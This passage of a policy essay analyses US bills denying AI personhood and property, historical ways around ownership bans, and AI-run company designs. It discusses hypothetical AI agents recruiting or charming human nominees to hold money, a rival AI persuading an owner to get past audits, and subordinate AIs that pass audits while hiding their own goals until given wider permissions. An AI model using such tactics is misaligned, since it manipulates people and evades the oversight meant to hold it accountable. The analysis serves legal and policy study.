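| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Also bars ownership | Failed |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Also bars ownership | In committee |

The older laws hardly concern AI. Idaho's also covers animals, inanimate objects and the environment, and its supporters were mostly reacting to campaigns to give rivers legal rights. Washington's bill lists AI with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). South Carolina's bill and one in Missouri use the same eleven categories, copied from Utah. Tennessee's law, by contrast, is only about machines. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's statutes, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

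Missouri's HB 1462 comes closest to Ohio's bill. Its official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, has nearly the same wording as Ohio's bill for the definition of a person, the declaration that AI systems are non-sentient and the ban on marriage. Wisconsin's AB 959 would also deny AI legal personhood, ban it from owning or controlling property, and keep it out of marriage and company office, according to the radio station MIX 108. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026) records one public hearing, on 4 February, and no vote. PRIA's *WI SB932 2025* lists the Senate version as failed.

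No state has yet enacted an express ban on AI property, but AI systems already can't own property anywhere in the United States because they lack legal personhood. Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola argue in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) that bans on AI personhood therefore have little immediate effect and mainly stop judges from recognising it later. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks courts might recognise it by analogy with corporations. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending personhood.

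For selection, this means a ban would not take legal ownership away from any agent. Agents today have practical control, through a wallet key or an owner who lets them spend, and most of these laws don't affect that control. Legislators are still proposing such laws. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that the Kentucky Democrat Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill under which AI could not be a person or be used as a shield from criminal liability.

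### Blame, wealth and the case for waiting

The sponsors' main concern is that people will blame AI for harm that humans caused. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, compares AI to a hammer and worries that the makers of self-driving cars will blame the software for crashes, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Claggett also has a religious reason. He believes that only humans bear the image of God, whatever abilities machines acquire.

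The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a broader case in *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel warns that a firm could set up an AI as a legal person, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when things go wrong. He cites the writer Yuval Noah Harari's fear that corporations with no humans in them could outcompete the others, lobby politicians and sue people. Unlike a company or a river, an AI system can also multiply into millions of copies with the same interests.

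Brakel separates "thin" personhood, chiefly the ability to own property, make contracts and go to court, from the "thick" kind that includes votes and free speech. Some of his arguments apply only to the thick kind. A million copies of an AI would swamp an election, but copying alone would not make them richer if they shared one account. His argument about liability shields does apply to property, because an AI person with almost no money would be ideally suited to being sued in place of the company that created it. Ohio's rule that AI cannot bear liability would prevent this.

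Alexander and Caviola agree that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood, but they object to settling the matter for more capable agents. If an agent acts on its own and causes harm, it may be hard to prove that any human was negligent. An agent that needs money or computing power for its goals would have a reason to obey the law if a court could take them away. They cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who helped write *How to Count AIs* and argue that owning property could help the law hold AI accountable.

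House Bill 469 would partly address the first of these points, because owners would be responsible for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. It would fail if nobody could find the owner or the owner could not pay.

Brakel replies to the second point that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI works like fining a person. Selection makes this uncertainty less important. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, charging agents for wrong answers raised accuracy although none of them knew the rule. Fines on AI-owned accounts could work the same way, by leaving agents that break the law with less to spend on copies. Fining the human owner has a similar effect if the owner then drops the agent. But an owner who is fond of the agent may pay the fine and keep it running.

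Rost objects that none of the laws he reviewed has a sunset clause, which would make a law lapse unless legislators renewed it. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. His concern is AI consciousness, but the case for review is at least as strong for property bans, since agents are quickly getting better at earning money.

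Alexander and Caviola also accept that legal rights could help a powerful AI accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, though they think a sufficiently powerful one might do so without such rights. They would prefer narrower bans, such as one on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. These would still restrict AI financially, so people who disagree about personhood could support the same bans. An AI agent under such a ban would need someone to open an account for it, and unless the law also included something like Ohio's attribution clause, the agent could look for whoever was easiest to persuade.

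## What happened when earlier laws barred people from money or property

No American state has yet expressly barred AI systems from owning property, so evidence about the effects of such a ban has to come from laws that restricted people and firms. Under some of those laws, the restricted activity continued in another form, in another place or through other people, which economists and criminologists call displacement. How much activity was displaced, and who gained from it, has varied a good deal.

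### The regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane, in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977), described regulation as a cycle. A rule stops people from doing something profitable, so they look for a way around it. Some find a substitute, and others copy it. Legislators see the copying as disrespect for the law and extend the rule to cover the substitute, so people start looking for another one. Kane expected a rule's unwanted effects to grow relative to its intended ones over time, because knowledge of the ways around it spreads.

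Kane called this process the regulatory dialectic. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, explained why regulators are usually slower. He assumed that bank managers adapt better on average than the several agencies that supervise them, so managers respond sooner when technology and markets change quickly. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, added that the process never ends. He also distinguished avoidance, which keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, from evasion, which breaks the rule.

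According to *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from Australia's central bank, the cycle starts when finding a way around a rule becomes cheaper than obeying it. Inflation in the 1970s made it more expensive for banks to obey limits on interest, while computers made new kinds of account cheaper to run.

Kane was arguing against government control of credit, and he picked examples in which controls had failed. One was Prohibition, which moved American drinkers from a legal market in medical prescriptions to bootleggers whose liquor was sometimes dangerous. But he thought penalties could work when the community strongly disapproved of the forbidden act.

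### Ceilings on bank interest

His other example was a limit on the interest banks could pay depositors. From 1933, American law banned interest on checking accounts and required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to cap the rates on savings deposits, a cap that became known as Regulation Q. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), many people at the time blamed the Depression partly on banks that had competed too hard for deposits and made poor investments to cover the cost.

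What a saver gains by avoiding such a cap is easy to write down:

gain = balance × (market rate − capped rate) − cost of moving the money.

For about thirty years, Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, usually paid less than the most that banks were allowed to pay on savings. In 1936 the bills paid less than a quarter of 1 per cent, while banks could pay up to 2.5 per cent. In 1955 the bills paid 1.75 per cent and the cap was still 2.5 per cent. By 1966 the bills paid nearly 5 per cent, and the cap was holding down savings rates even though the Federal Reserve had raised it repeatedly.

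Banks first responded by competing for customers in ways the cap did not cover. They gave new depositors toasters and umbrellas and provided services such as check writing below cost. Kane notes that regulators had to restrict the gifts almost from the beginning. A ban on AI wealth might similarly lead agents to put more effort into charming people, if they can get resources that way.

Money market funds were a more serious challenge. Regulators had lifted the cap on interest for bank certificates of $100,000 or more in two steps, in 1970 and 1973, because large investors could easily take their money elsewhere. A household with $1,000 couldn't buy such a certificate, but a fund that pooled the savings of a hundred such households could. The household could withdraw its money at any time and, in many funds, write checks against it. Legally, the household owned shares in the fund, not a deposit,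 so the cap did not apply.

The first fund opened in 1972, but the growth came later:

| Date | Assets of money market funds |
|---|---|
| December 1975 | $3.7 billion |
| Late 1977 | $3–4 billion |
| March 1980 | $60 billion |
| June 1981 | $120 billion |
| Mid-December 1982 | $232 billion |
| Early April 1983 | about $180 billion |

The first figure comes from Kane. Cook and Duffield, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reported that assets barely changed until interest rates began to rise in late 1977. Savers had been able to get around the cap for five years before many of them had a strong reason to do so.

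Regulators tried to slow the funds' growth in March 1980 by making them deposit 15 per cent of any increase in their assets with the Federal Reserve, without interest. The Federal Reserve lifted the requirement in July. Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that managers had easily adapted by "cloning" their funds to suit the rule. He warned that if Congress imposed strict controls on the funds, it would soon be holding hearings about whatever replaced them. He still asked for a narrower rule requiring reserves against fund shares that people used like checking accounts. Congress declined after the industry and its regulator argued that the funds were different enough from banks.

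Congress ended the cycle by phasing out the cap, starting in 1980. In 1982 it ordered regulators to let banks offer an account that could compete with money market funds. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1982) announced that the account would start on 14 December, with no limit on interest for balances of at least $2,500. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *On the Offensive* (1983), the account had drawn more than $333 billion by early April 1983, of which perhaps $40 billion came from money market funds. The funds lost a little over a fifth of their assets.

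Most of the money therefore stayed in the funds after the reason for leaving the banks had gone. The number of funds grew from 90 in 1980 to 649 by 1990. Some of the money had probably never been there for that reason, since Volcker noted that bank trust departments used the funds for low-cost, diversified investment. But the episode suggests that repealing a rule does not necessarily bring back the activity it drove away.

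The rule hurt people it was meant to help. Kane pointed out that savers with too little money to join a pool could not earn a return above inflation. Smaller banks lost deposits, while the funds bought certificates mostly from large banks. Federal insurance did not cover the funds, and in September 2008 a large one lost money on the debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors withdrew more than $400 billion from the riskier kind of fund, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025), and the Federal Reserve had to make emergency loans. Legislators had capped interest to make banking safer, but the cap helped this uninsured industry grow.

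### Land held for the Church

Unlike Regulation Q, which restricted a type of payment, medieval English kings restricted a type of owner. A lord collected money when a tenant died and the heir took over the land, and he managed the land himself if the heir was a child. A monastery never died and had no heirs, so a lord whose land passed to one lost this income for good. People called such land mortmain, or "dead hand". *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, in Fordham's Internet History Sourcebooks, describes Edward I's law as an attempt to keep land from passing to immortal institutions, where the Crown could not control or tax it.

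The Church went on acquiring land. Within six months the Crown issued the first licence to give land to a religious house, and an elaborate system of permissions developed. In the 1290s and 1300s Edward added further requirements, including the consent of any lords between the donor and the king. The Crown also came to make money from the licences, although that was not their original purpose.

Religious houses also got around the law through nominees. A donor gave land to people who held the legal title "to the use of" the monastery, and the monastery took the rents. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica's early nineteenth-century article *Mortmain*, the courts of equity, which clergymen then ran, treated the nominees as bound in conscience to pay over what the land earned. The article credits this device with introducing the trust into English law. In 1391, 112 years after Edward's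 law, a statute extended the requirement for a royal licence to land held in this way.

Nobody knows what share of gifts went through nominees, because private arrangements were less likely than licences to appear in the royal records. Historians also dispute whether the Church was acquiring land at a threatening rate before 1279. It is clearer why the arrangement worked, since a monastery could turn to a court if a nominee kept the rents.

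An AI agent cannot take its nominee to court, so a person who agrees to hold money for it can keep the money. The agent can prevent this only by keeping that person loyal, paid or hopeful of more. Nominees might therefore be less useful to an agent than they were to an abbot, and a ban might cut an agent's resources by more than the earlier laws cut the Church's. The agent would also have to rely on its skill in recruiting people for some of the protection that the Church got from the courts.

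### Farms in children's names

California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning land or leasing it for more than three years. Federal law denied citizenship to Asian immigrants, and the state's legislators were targeting Japanese farmers. The law was racial discrimination against people, and the comparison with AI concerns only how people get around a ban on ownership.

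The limit on leases hurt strawberry farmers badly. According to an EBSCO reference article, strawberry plants took three years to produce berries fit to sell, so a lease would end just as the crop began to pay. Japanese farmers were growing 70 per cent of California's strawberries at the time.

Farmers could easily arrange for others to hold the land, however. Children born in the United States were citizens, so parents bought land in a child's name and ran it as guardians or through a trust. Others formed companies that held the title, with the farmers as shareholders, and some relied on friends who were citizens. The law was meant to reduce Japanese ownership, but it did not do so in its first seven years. *Alien Land Laws*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Japanese landholdings increased after 1913. Higher demand for food during the First World War contributed to the increase, and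 many farmers still avoided long commitments.

In 1920 California's voters passed a ballot initiative, with a majority in every county, that stopped immigrants from leasing farmland at all and from using companies or their children as intermediaries to buy it. Legislators tightened the law again in 1923 and 1927. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, anyone who conspired to evade it risked up to two years in prison. Japanese-owned land declined throughout the decade. Some farmers left California, and two brothers decided to try Oregon, but Oregon, Washington and other states passed similar laws between 1921 and 1925.

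The decline is the best evidence in these cases that a law can stop barred people from using intermediaries. It isn't conclusive, because farm prices collapsed after the war and the 1920 law also banned leases. The farmers lost land and years of work because of the law, which is a reason to judge it by more than its effectiveness.

The route through a citizen child did not stay completely closed. *California's Alien Land Laws* (Rimer, 2024) reports that Fred Oyama was six when his father put the family's vegetable farm in Chula Vista in his name. California tried to take the land, but in 1948 the United States Supreme Court ruled that this denied the boy, an American citizen, the equal protection of the law. The state could therefore deny rights to the father more easily than to his son. *California Alien Land Law*, another encyclopedia entry, records that voters repealed the law in 1956.

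Legislators who wanted to stop people from holding money for AI systems would face a milder form of the same difficulty. An AI system has no constitutional rights for a court to weigh, but the people holding the money do, and the rule would limit what they may do with property that is legally theirs.

### Crime that did not move

Kane's theory could suggest that restrictions merely push an activity elsewhere. Criminologists have tested that idea more systematically, because critics of crime prevention often say that locking one house sends the burglar to another.

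Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for instance with better lighting, locks or cameras. The evaluations provided 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. They found such displacement in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders do not know exactly where the new cameras are, or decide that the whole neighbourhood has become too risky.

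In 13 of the studies the reviewers could also compare the size of the two effects. Where crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area. The usual yardstick is a ratio,

displacement quotient = change in the surrounding area ÷ change in the protected area,

with both changes measured against a control area elsewhere. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 70 on the protected streets, rise from 100 to 110 on the streets around them, and stay at 100 in the control area. The quotient is 10 ÷ −30, or −0.33, so a third of the gain has leaked away. A quotient below −1 would mean that the measure had done more harm than good, and a positive one would mean that the benefits had spread.

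This is better evidence on how often displacement happens than any of the historical cases, since people remember Regulation Q and the mortmain statutes partly because the avoidance was so inventive. But an evaluator who watches only the neighbouring streets will miss a burglar who moves to another town or takes up fraud. Burglars also seldom have an equivalent of the money market fund, a legal business that competes to serve them and does the work of getting around the restriction.

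The evidence also addresses a slightly different question from the one about AI, because criminologists study whether total crime falls. In the required-holder example from the opening model, total earnings do fall. The ban takes 12 units out of the agent's own hands and 4.8 come back through a person, a quotient of −0.4 if the person's account counts as the surrounding area. That would be a success by the standards of crime prevention, but the ban also strengthens selection on recruiting, which a count of the total would miss.

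### What carries over to AI

The historical cases suggest that displacement is likely when the forbidden thing is valuable, a close substitute exists and somebody is willing to act as an intermediary. In 1936 there was nothing to gain from avoiding Regulation Q, so nobody needed a money market fund. Most AI agents that try to support themselves are in a similar position today, because nobody has much reason to set up an elaborate arrangement for an agent that earns about $4 a week. A ban passed now might therefore look successful for years, until agents began to earn serious money. The supply of nominees could then grow as quickly as money market funds did after 1977.

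Having a person hold assets for an AI agent is an unusually close substitute for letting the agent own them. A farm in a son's name grew the same vegetables, and money in a person's bank account pays for the same server as money in an agent's wallet. An agent with a reliable nominee does not need makeshift money like the kind prisoners use. The agent's developer or owner is usually available as a willing intermediary, and Ohio's House Bill 469 would assign the agent's assets to that person without penalising anyone for spending them as the agent suggests. California's experience after 1920 suggests that whether a ban prevents such arrangements depends on penalties for intermediaries.

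Seven years passed between California's first law and the ballot initiative that targeted the intermediaries, and ten between the first money market fund and an account that let banks compete with it. If Kane is right that fast technical change speeds up avoidance and slows down regulators, a legislature that meets for a few months a year would struggle to keep up with software that developers update every few weeks.

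One large difference between these cases and AI is that the monks, farmers and fund managers knew what the law forbade and chose their intermediaries deliberately. Among AI agents, selection could favour those that work through people without anyone intending it. Suppose a ban leaves owners holding the money, and some agents happen to thank their owners warmly and report their progress every day. If those owners keep paying for the server more often than others do, such agents will become more common, even though neither the agents nor their owners set out to avoid the ban.

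Some lessons from human cases are therefore unreliable for AI. A burglar who hears about cameras may give up, and such deterrence probably explains much of the diffusion of benefits that Guerette and Bowers found. An agent that doesn't know about a law can't be deterred by it, so the law would have to deter the people the agent works through. A penalty of two years in prison would drive off most potential nominees, though the few agents that still found one would have a larger advantage.

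Selection without foresight also finds ways around a law more slowly than a good lawyer would, for the reason Lo and Zhao give. That difference would disappear if an AI agent could understand the statute and deliberately looked for a nominee, much as the monks did.

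## Companies run by AI: memberless LLCs, Argentina's bill and the A-corp proposal

A medieval monastery could rely on its nominees because a court would hold them to their promises. An AI agent has no standing in court, but a company can own a bank account, sign a lease and sue anyone who steals its money. An agent that controlled a company would therefore have most of the benefits of ownership without owning anything itself. Some American lawyers think existing law already allows this. Argentina's government has proposed a new type of company run by software, and two law professors and a philosopher have designed another.

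### How a limited liability company works

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal person separate from its owners, who are called members. The company owns its assets and owes its debts. If it fails, the members ordinarily lose only what they put in. The members agree on who makes the decisions in a contract called the operating agreement. They can run the company themselves or appoint a manager who owns no part of it.

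Suppose Ana and Ben each put $5,000 into an LLC that rents out bicycles, and appoint Carla to manage it. Carla can spend the company's money but has no claim on it. Ana and Ben have a claim on the profits, but the operating agreement can bar them from overruling Carla on prices. If an injured customer wins $50,000, the company pays what it has, and Ana and Ben lose at most the $10,000 they put in, unless they were personally at fault.

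The law is stricter about who runs a corporation than about who runs an LLC, because LLC statutes leave far more to the operating agreement. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues point out.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, used that freedom in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed the idea a year later in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular piece of software determines, and then withdraws. The company still exists and owns its assets, and the agreement still ties its actions to the software. Nobody has a claim on the profits or the power to change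 the instructions.

The software never becomes a legal person in this arrangement. The company's rules refer to the software's output, much as a loan contract might refer to a published interest rate. A bar on AI officers like the one in Ohio's House Bill 469 might not prevent the arrangement, because the software holds no office.

Such a company would give an agent like Automaton's clear legal title to its funds, and customers would have a legal entity to contract with. If a person holding its coins refused to return them, the company could in principle sue, though a lawyer would want to know who was entitled to give instructions.

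### Does the company survive?

Bayern's last step is the disputed one. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. It also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern takes this to mean that the founder can override the rule in the operating agreement before she leaves.

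Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected the argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Critics like Scherer hold that the statutes dissolve a company left without members, and that courts will not let an operating agreement get around this. The uniform act's definition of an operating agreement supports their view. It requires an agreement of all the members, including a sole member, and once the founder leaves, the company has no members. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) to the prediction that courts would find some way to block the arrangement, and stressed that LLC law is meant to be flexible.

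Bayern's argument is weaker under Delaware's statute, which defines an LLC as having one or more members. A company that loses its last member dissolves unless somebody replaces that member within 90 days. The operating agreement may set a different period, so a founder could choose a hundred years, but a judge might well see that as an attempt to defeat the rule.

Wyoming's LLC statute also has the 90-day rule. In 2021 the state added rules for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run partly on shared software and often let people vote with digital tokens. Those rules let a company declare itself "algorithmically managed". But that does not mean the company can do without members, and Wyoming's ordinary LLC law applies to anything the DAO rules don't cover.

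On the statutes' wording alone, the critics have the better case in Delaware, and the question is open under the uniform act. Bayern also suggests avoiding the problem by making two LLCs each other's only member, so that both always have a member and the 90 days never begin. A court could still treat the pair as a sham, but it would need some reason other than a missing member.

No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind, and there seems to be no well-documented case of anyone forming one since 2025. The lack of cases is weak evidence that none exists, because state registers usually do not list an LLC's members. But there is also little reason to form one, since a founder who remains a member can still let software run the business, keep the profits, and step in when something breaks.

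### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's method works and was alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies with no human controllers would prosper first and most in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to send to prison gives them their greatest advantage over companies run by people. A company's legal identity would also help the software trade and build up wealth without revealing that no human controlled it.

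LoPucki thought company law could do little about this, for several reasons. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and companies can move quickly from one legal system to another. States compete to register companies, so a state that imposed strict rules would mostly lose business. Governments also don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners and controllers to the Treasury. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

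Banks are a more practical obstacle. An American bank ordinarily has to identify a living person who controls a company before it opens an account, so it would be hard for a company without one to use dollars. Opening a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require this identification.

In the opening model, Bayern's company is an agent under no ban. It keeps its income, no person has to let the money through, and recruiting people benefits it only as much as before. If the critics are right, the company has 90 days to find a new member. Suppose its chance of finding one is h/10, where h is its software's recruiting skill. A company with skill 4 then survives 40 per cent of the time, and one with skill 5 survives 50 per cent of the time. Selection on recruiting is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which is as strong as with separate routes under a complete ban. But if the new member stays, this selection acts only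 once.

LoPucki's argument still counts against Bayern's company, even though the company puts little pressure on software to win people over. Selection by earnings could push the company towards illegal work, as it could Automaton's agents, and a court can take only what the company holds.

### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, in which AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Yuval Noah Harari criticised the announcement, warning that giving AI too much power could weaken corporate accountability.

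The text behind the announcement is part of a 277-article bill to replace Argentina's 1972 company law. According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, the bill defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Its name would have to include the word "Automatizada". The company would still be the legal person and own the assets, so an AI system would gain control over property but not legal personhood.

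Accounts of the original text differ on how many people such a company would need. CNA reported that a human administrator would have to oversee operations and that administrators using AI to make decisions would still have to supervise the outcome. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who read the version sent to the Senate as allowing AI agents to fill the board. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), human shareholders are optional, and the clearest requirements for human involvement are in the bill's separate form for DAOs. That form needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations while it is being set up.

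Events in the Senate support the looser reading. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a change that would require automated companies to have identifiable humans responsible for them. According to El Cronista, allied senators had made this a condition of their support because they did not want the use of a computer program to leave no one responsible. They would have had less reason to insist if the original bill had already made this clear. The accounts may also address different questions, since a bill can require an administrator without making that person financially liable.

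Under article 14 of the original bill, an automated company is liable, with its own assets, for the damage its AI causes. Suppose a company has $10,000 and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but the company's expected payment is only $100. If the activity earns $3,000 a year, the company profits by continuing, although the expected damage to others is more than three times its earnings. If a responsible person with $200,000 of savings is also liable, the expected payment rises to $2,100, and the activity is still profitable.

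Ricardo Nissen, who used to run the country's main companies regulator, made this complaint more bluntly at a hearing in August. La Nación's *Senado* quotes him as saying the bill's main purpose is for business owners to answer for nothing. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* reports support for the bill from the head of Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, who thinks digital records would make companies easier to monitor, and from Emiliano Kargieman, a technology executive who sees a historic opportunity for the country.

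The bill is still in the Senate. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it at the first committee hearing on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee did not return to the bill until August. Experts were again divided at a later hearing, and one asked senators to reject the reform and amend the existing law instead (El Día, *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). The president's office told CNA that no company had yet committed to an investment connected with the bill.

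### A stricter Argentine version

A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but defines the human's role in much more detail. Every such company would need a permanent compliance officer who lives in Argentina and is responsible for the lawful operation of its software, its taxes, and its duties to workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the administrators and partners who had tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for debts incurred during it.

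American LLC law dissolves a company that has no members. This bill would let the company continue and make the people around it pay. That gives those people a strong reason to fill the post, but it works only if they exist and have money. The bill would also require companies above a certain size or level of risk to carry insurance. In the example above, a fair premium would be about $10,000 a year, so an activity that earned $3,000 would stop.

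A compliance officer could also become a cheap formality. Companies might hire professionals who sign for hundreds of clients, as some firms already do for offshore companies. That could be better than having AI systems depend on admirers, because it would select less strongly for skill at recruiting people. The agent in the required-holder example had 16 units of resources before the ban. If it can keep all of its income by paying an officer a flat fee of 2 units, it has 14 units left, and recruiting skill earns it nothing extra. If each unit of recruiting skill instead lowers the fee by half a unit, selection on recruiting is 0.5/14, or about 0.04. That is about a quarter of what it was when the holder decided how much of the money to pass on.

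The officer's signature would then be a weak safeguard. Someone who works a 40-hour week and signs for 200 companies has 12 minutes a week for each. The Buenos Aires researchers warned that people who are too remote from the consequences of automated decisions may have an incentive to supervise less. They also noted that AI systems can run as many copies at once, which makes it harder to apply controls designed for individual people.

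### The A-corp

Both Argentine bills start from a company and deal with which humans should be responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* starts with the AI systems and the difficulty of telling them apart. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of these agents connected to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the connection or how many there were.

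Arbel and colleagues separate two problems in that story. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting each action to a human who could have prevented it. The second, thick identity, is identifying lasting AI agents with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They think holding humans liable will not be enough alone, because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews.

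The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable humans must own it, but AI systems run it, and it can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an action legally counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The human owner grants the certificate to an AI manager, which can then give other AI systems limited permissions, for example to buy supplies up to a fixed sum.

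This design solves the thin problem fairly directly, because every valid action leads back to a registered owner. Yonathan Arbel, one of the three scholars, told CNA that Argentina's bill could also benefit from giving AI agents a digital ID.

The thick problem depends on incentives and selection. An AI manager that shares control with an AI that has other goals risks losing the company's money and computing power, so it will check, audit and test before it delegates. Suppose that a subordinate with the same goals would bring in 10 units, and one with different goals would take everything it could reach. If p is the probability that the goals match and L is what the subordinate could take, delegating is worthwhile when

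10p > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(10 + L).

The manager should be at least 91 per cent sure of the subordinate if it could empty an account of 100 units, but 33 per cent is enough if its permission covers only 5. The formula fits the prediction in *How to Count AIs* that the most powerful AI systems in an A-corp will share its goals, while the lower-level ones may not.

Selection is supposed to shift assets away from A-corps whose managers fail to guard against disloyal subordinates. If careful A-corps lose 1 per cent of their assets to such subordinates in each round, careless ones lose 10 per cent, and the two groups are otherwise identical and start with equal assets, the careful ones will hold about 87 per cent of the total after twenty rounds. The surviving companies should behave like single agents with steady goals, so a fine could deter them.

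The argument is plausible, but it works only if failing A-corps go out of business. An owner who keeps funding a careless company removes the selection pressure. Experience with supposedly self-funded agents suggests this would be common at first, since most of them depend on other people's money. Selection also favours subordinates that appear to share the manager's goals, so an AI that passed every audit while waiting for wider permissions would do well until it acted on its own goals. Goals can also be coherent without being good, and an A-corp that reliably pursued growth by legal but unpleasant means would easily survive selection.

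### The owner as a target

The A-corp gives an AI system fewer reasons to recruit people. The company holds the money and can sue anyone who steals it, so the AI doesn't need a friendly nominee to hold it. Salib and Goldstein also argue that legal rights would give AI systems less reason for conflict with people.

But the human owner can take money out, which can affect selection. The separate-routes agent earns 12 units from sales and receives 4 from people who like it. If the owner takes half of everything, the agent keeps 8 units and each extra unit of recruiting skill adds half a unit, so selection on recruiting is 0.5/8, or about 0.06, the same as without an owner. If those people instead lend computers or their own time, the owner can't take half of that, so the agent has 10 units and selection on recruiting rises to 0.10. A dividend taken only from sales therefore works like a partial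 ban on wealth.

The effect is larger if the owner decides each year how much money to take out of the company. An AI manager whose owner leaves more in out of affection or trust has more to spend than an equally profitable manager with a sceptical owner. This is the required-holder case, with selection on recruiting of up to 0.14. A dividend fixed by contract would remove most of the effect.

Arbel and colleagues expect careful A-corps to survive because companies that lose control of their certificate disappear. Companies also disappear when their owners lose interest and close them, so the ones left will tend to have managers that are good at screening other AI systems and keeping their owner content. The owner also chooses who gets the certificate, so a rival AI that could not get past the manager's audits might do better by persuading the owner to appoint it instead.

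Owners might have to answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented. As under Ohio's bill, this would make cautious people either watch the company closely or refuse to own one. Arbel and colleagues expect that too few people will adopt the A-corp voluntarily, and consider legal mandates. If the law refused to recognise any AI action outside an A-corp, it would ban AI from holding wealth independently except through an A-corp, and every agent would need a human owner to use one.

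### What the human can refuse

The designs differ most in what the human can stop.

| Design | Is a human needed? | What can the human veto? | Case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC, if Bayern is right | Only to form it | Nothing after withdrawing | No ban; selection on recruiting unchanged |
| Memberless LLC, if the critics are right | A new member within 90 days | Joining, and whatever the agreement then allows | Required holder, mostly at one moment |
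| Argentina's original bill | Disputed | Disputed | No ban if AI agents can fill the board; otherwise close to a required holder |
| Argentina's bill with the August change | Yes, an identifiable responsible person | At least whether to serve; more depends on the final text | Required holder, weak if companies can hire one for a standard fee |
| A-corp | Yes, a registered owner | Who first gets the certificate, and probably how much profit stays in | Required holder, strong if the owner decides freely |

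A human who can refuse individual payments protects the public better than one who can only resign, but the AI also has more reason to try to influence that person. Separating the roles may partly solve this. The AI would gain less by persuading someone who reviews payments for a fixed salary and has no power over the company's budget than by persuading an owner who controls everything. Auditors who moved between companies every few months would be even harder to win over, since the AI would lose any goodwill it had built each time one left.

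## Truth Terminal: an AI whose money is held by its maker

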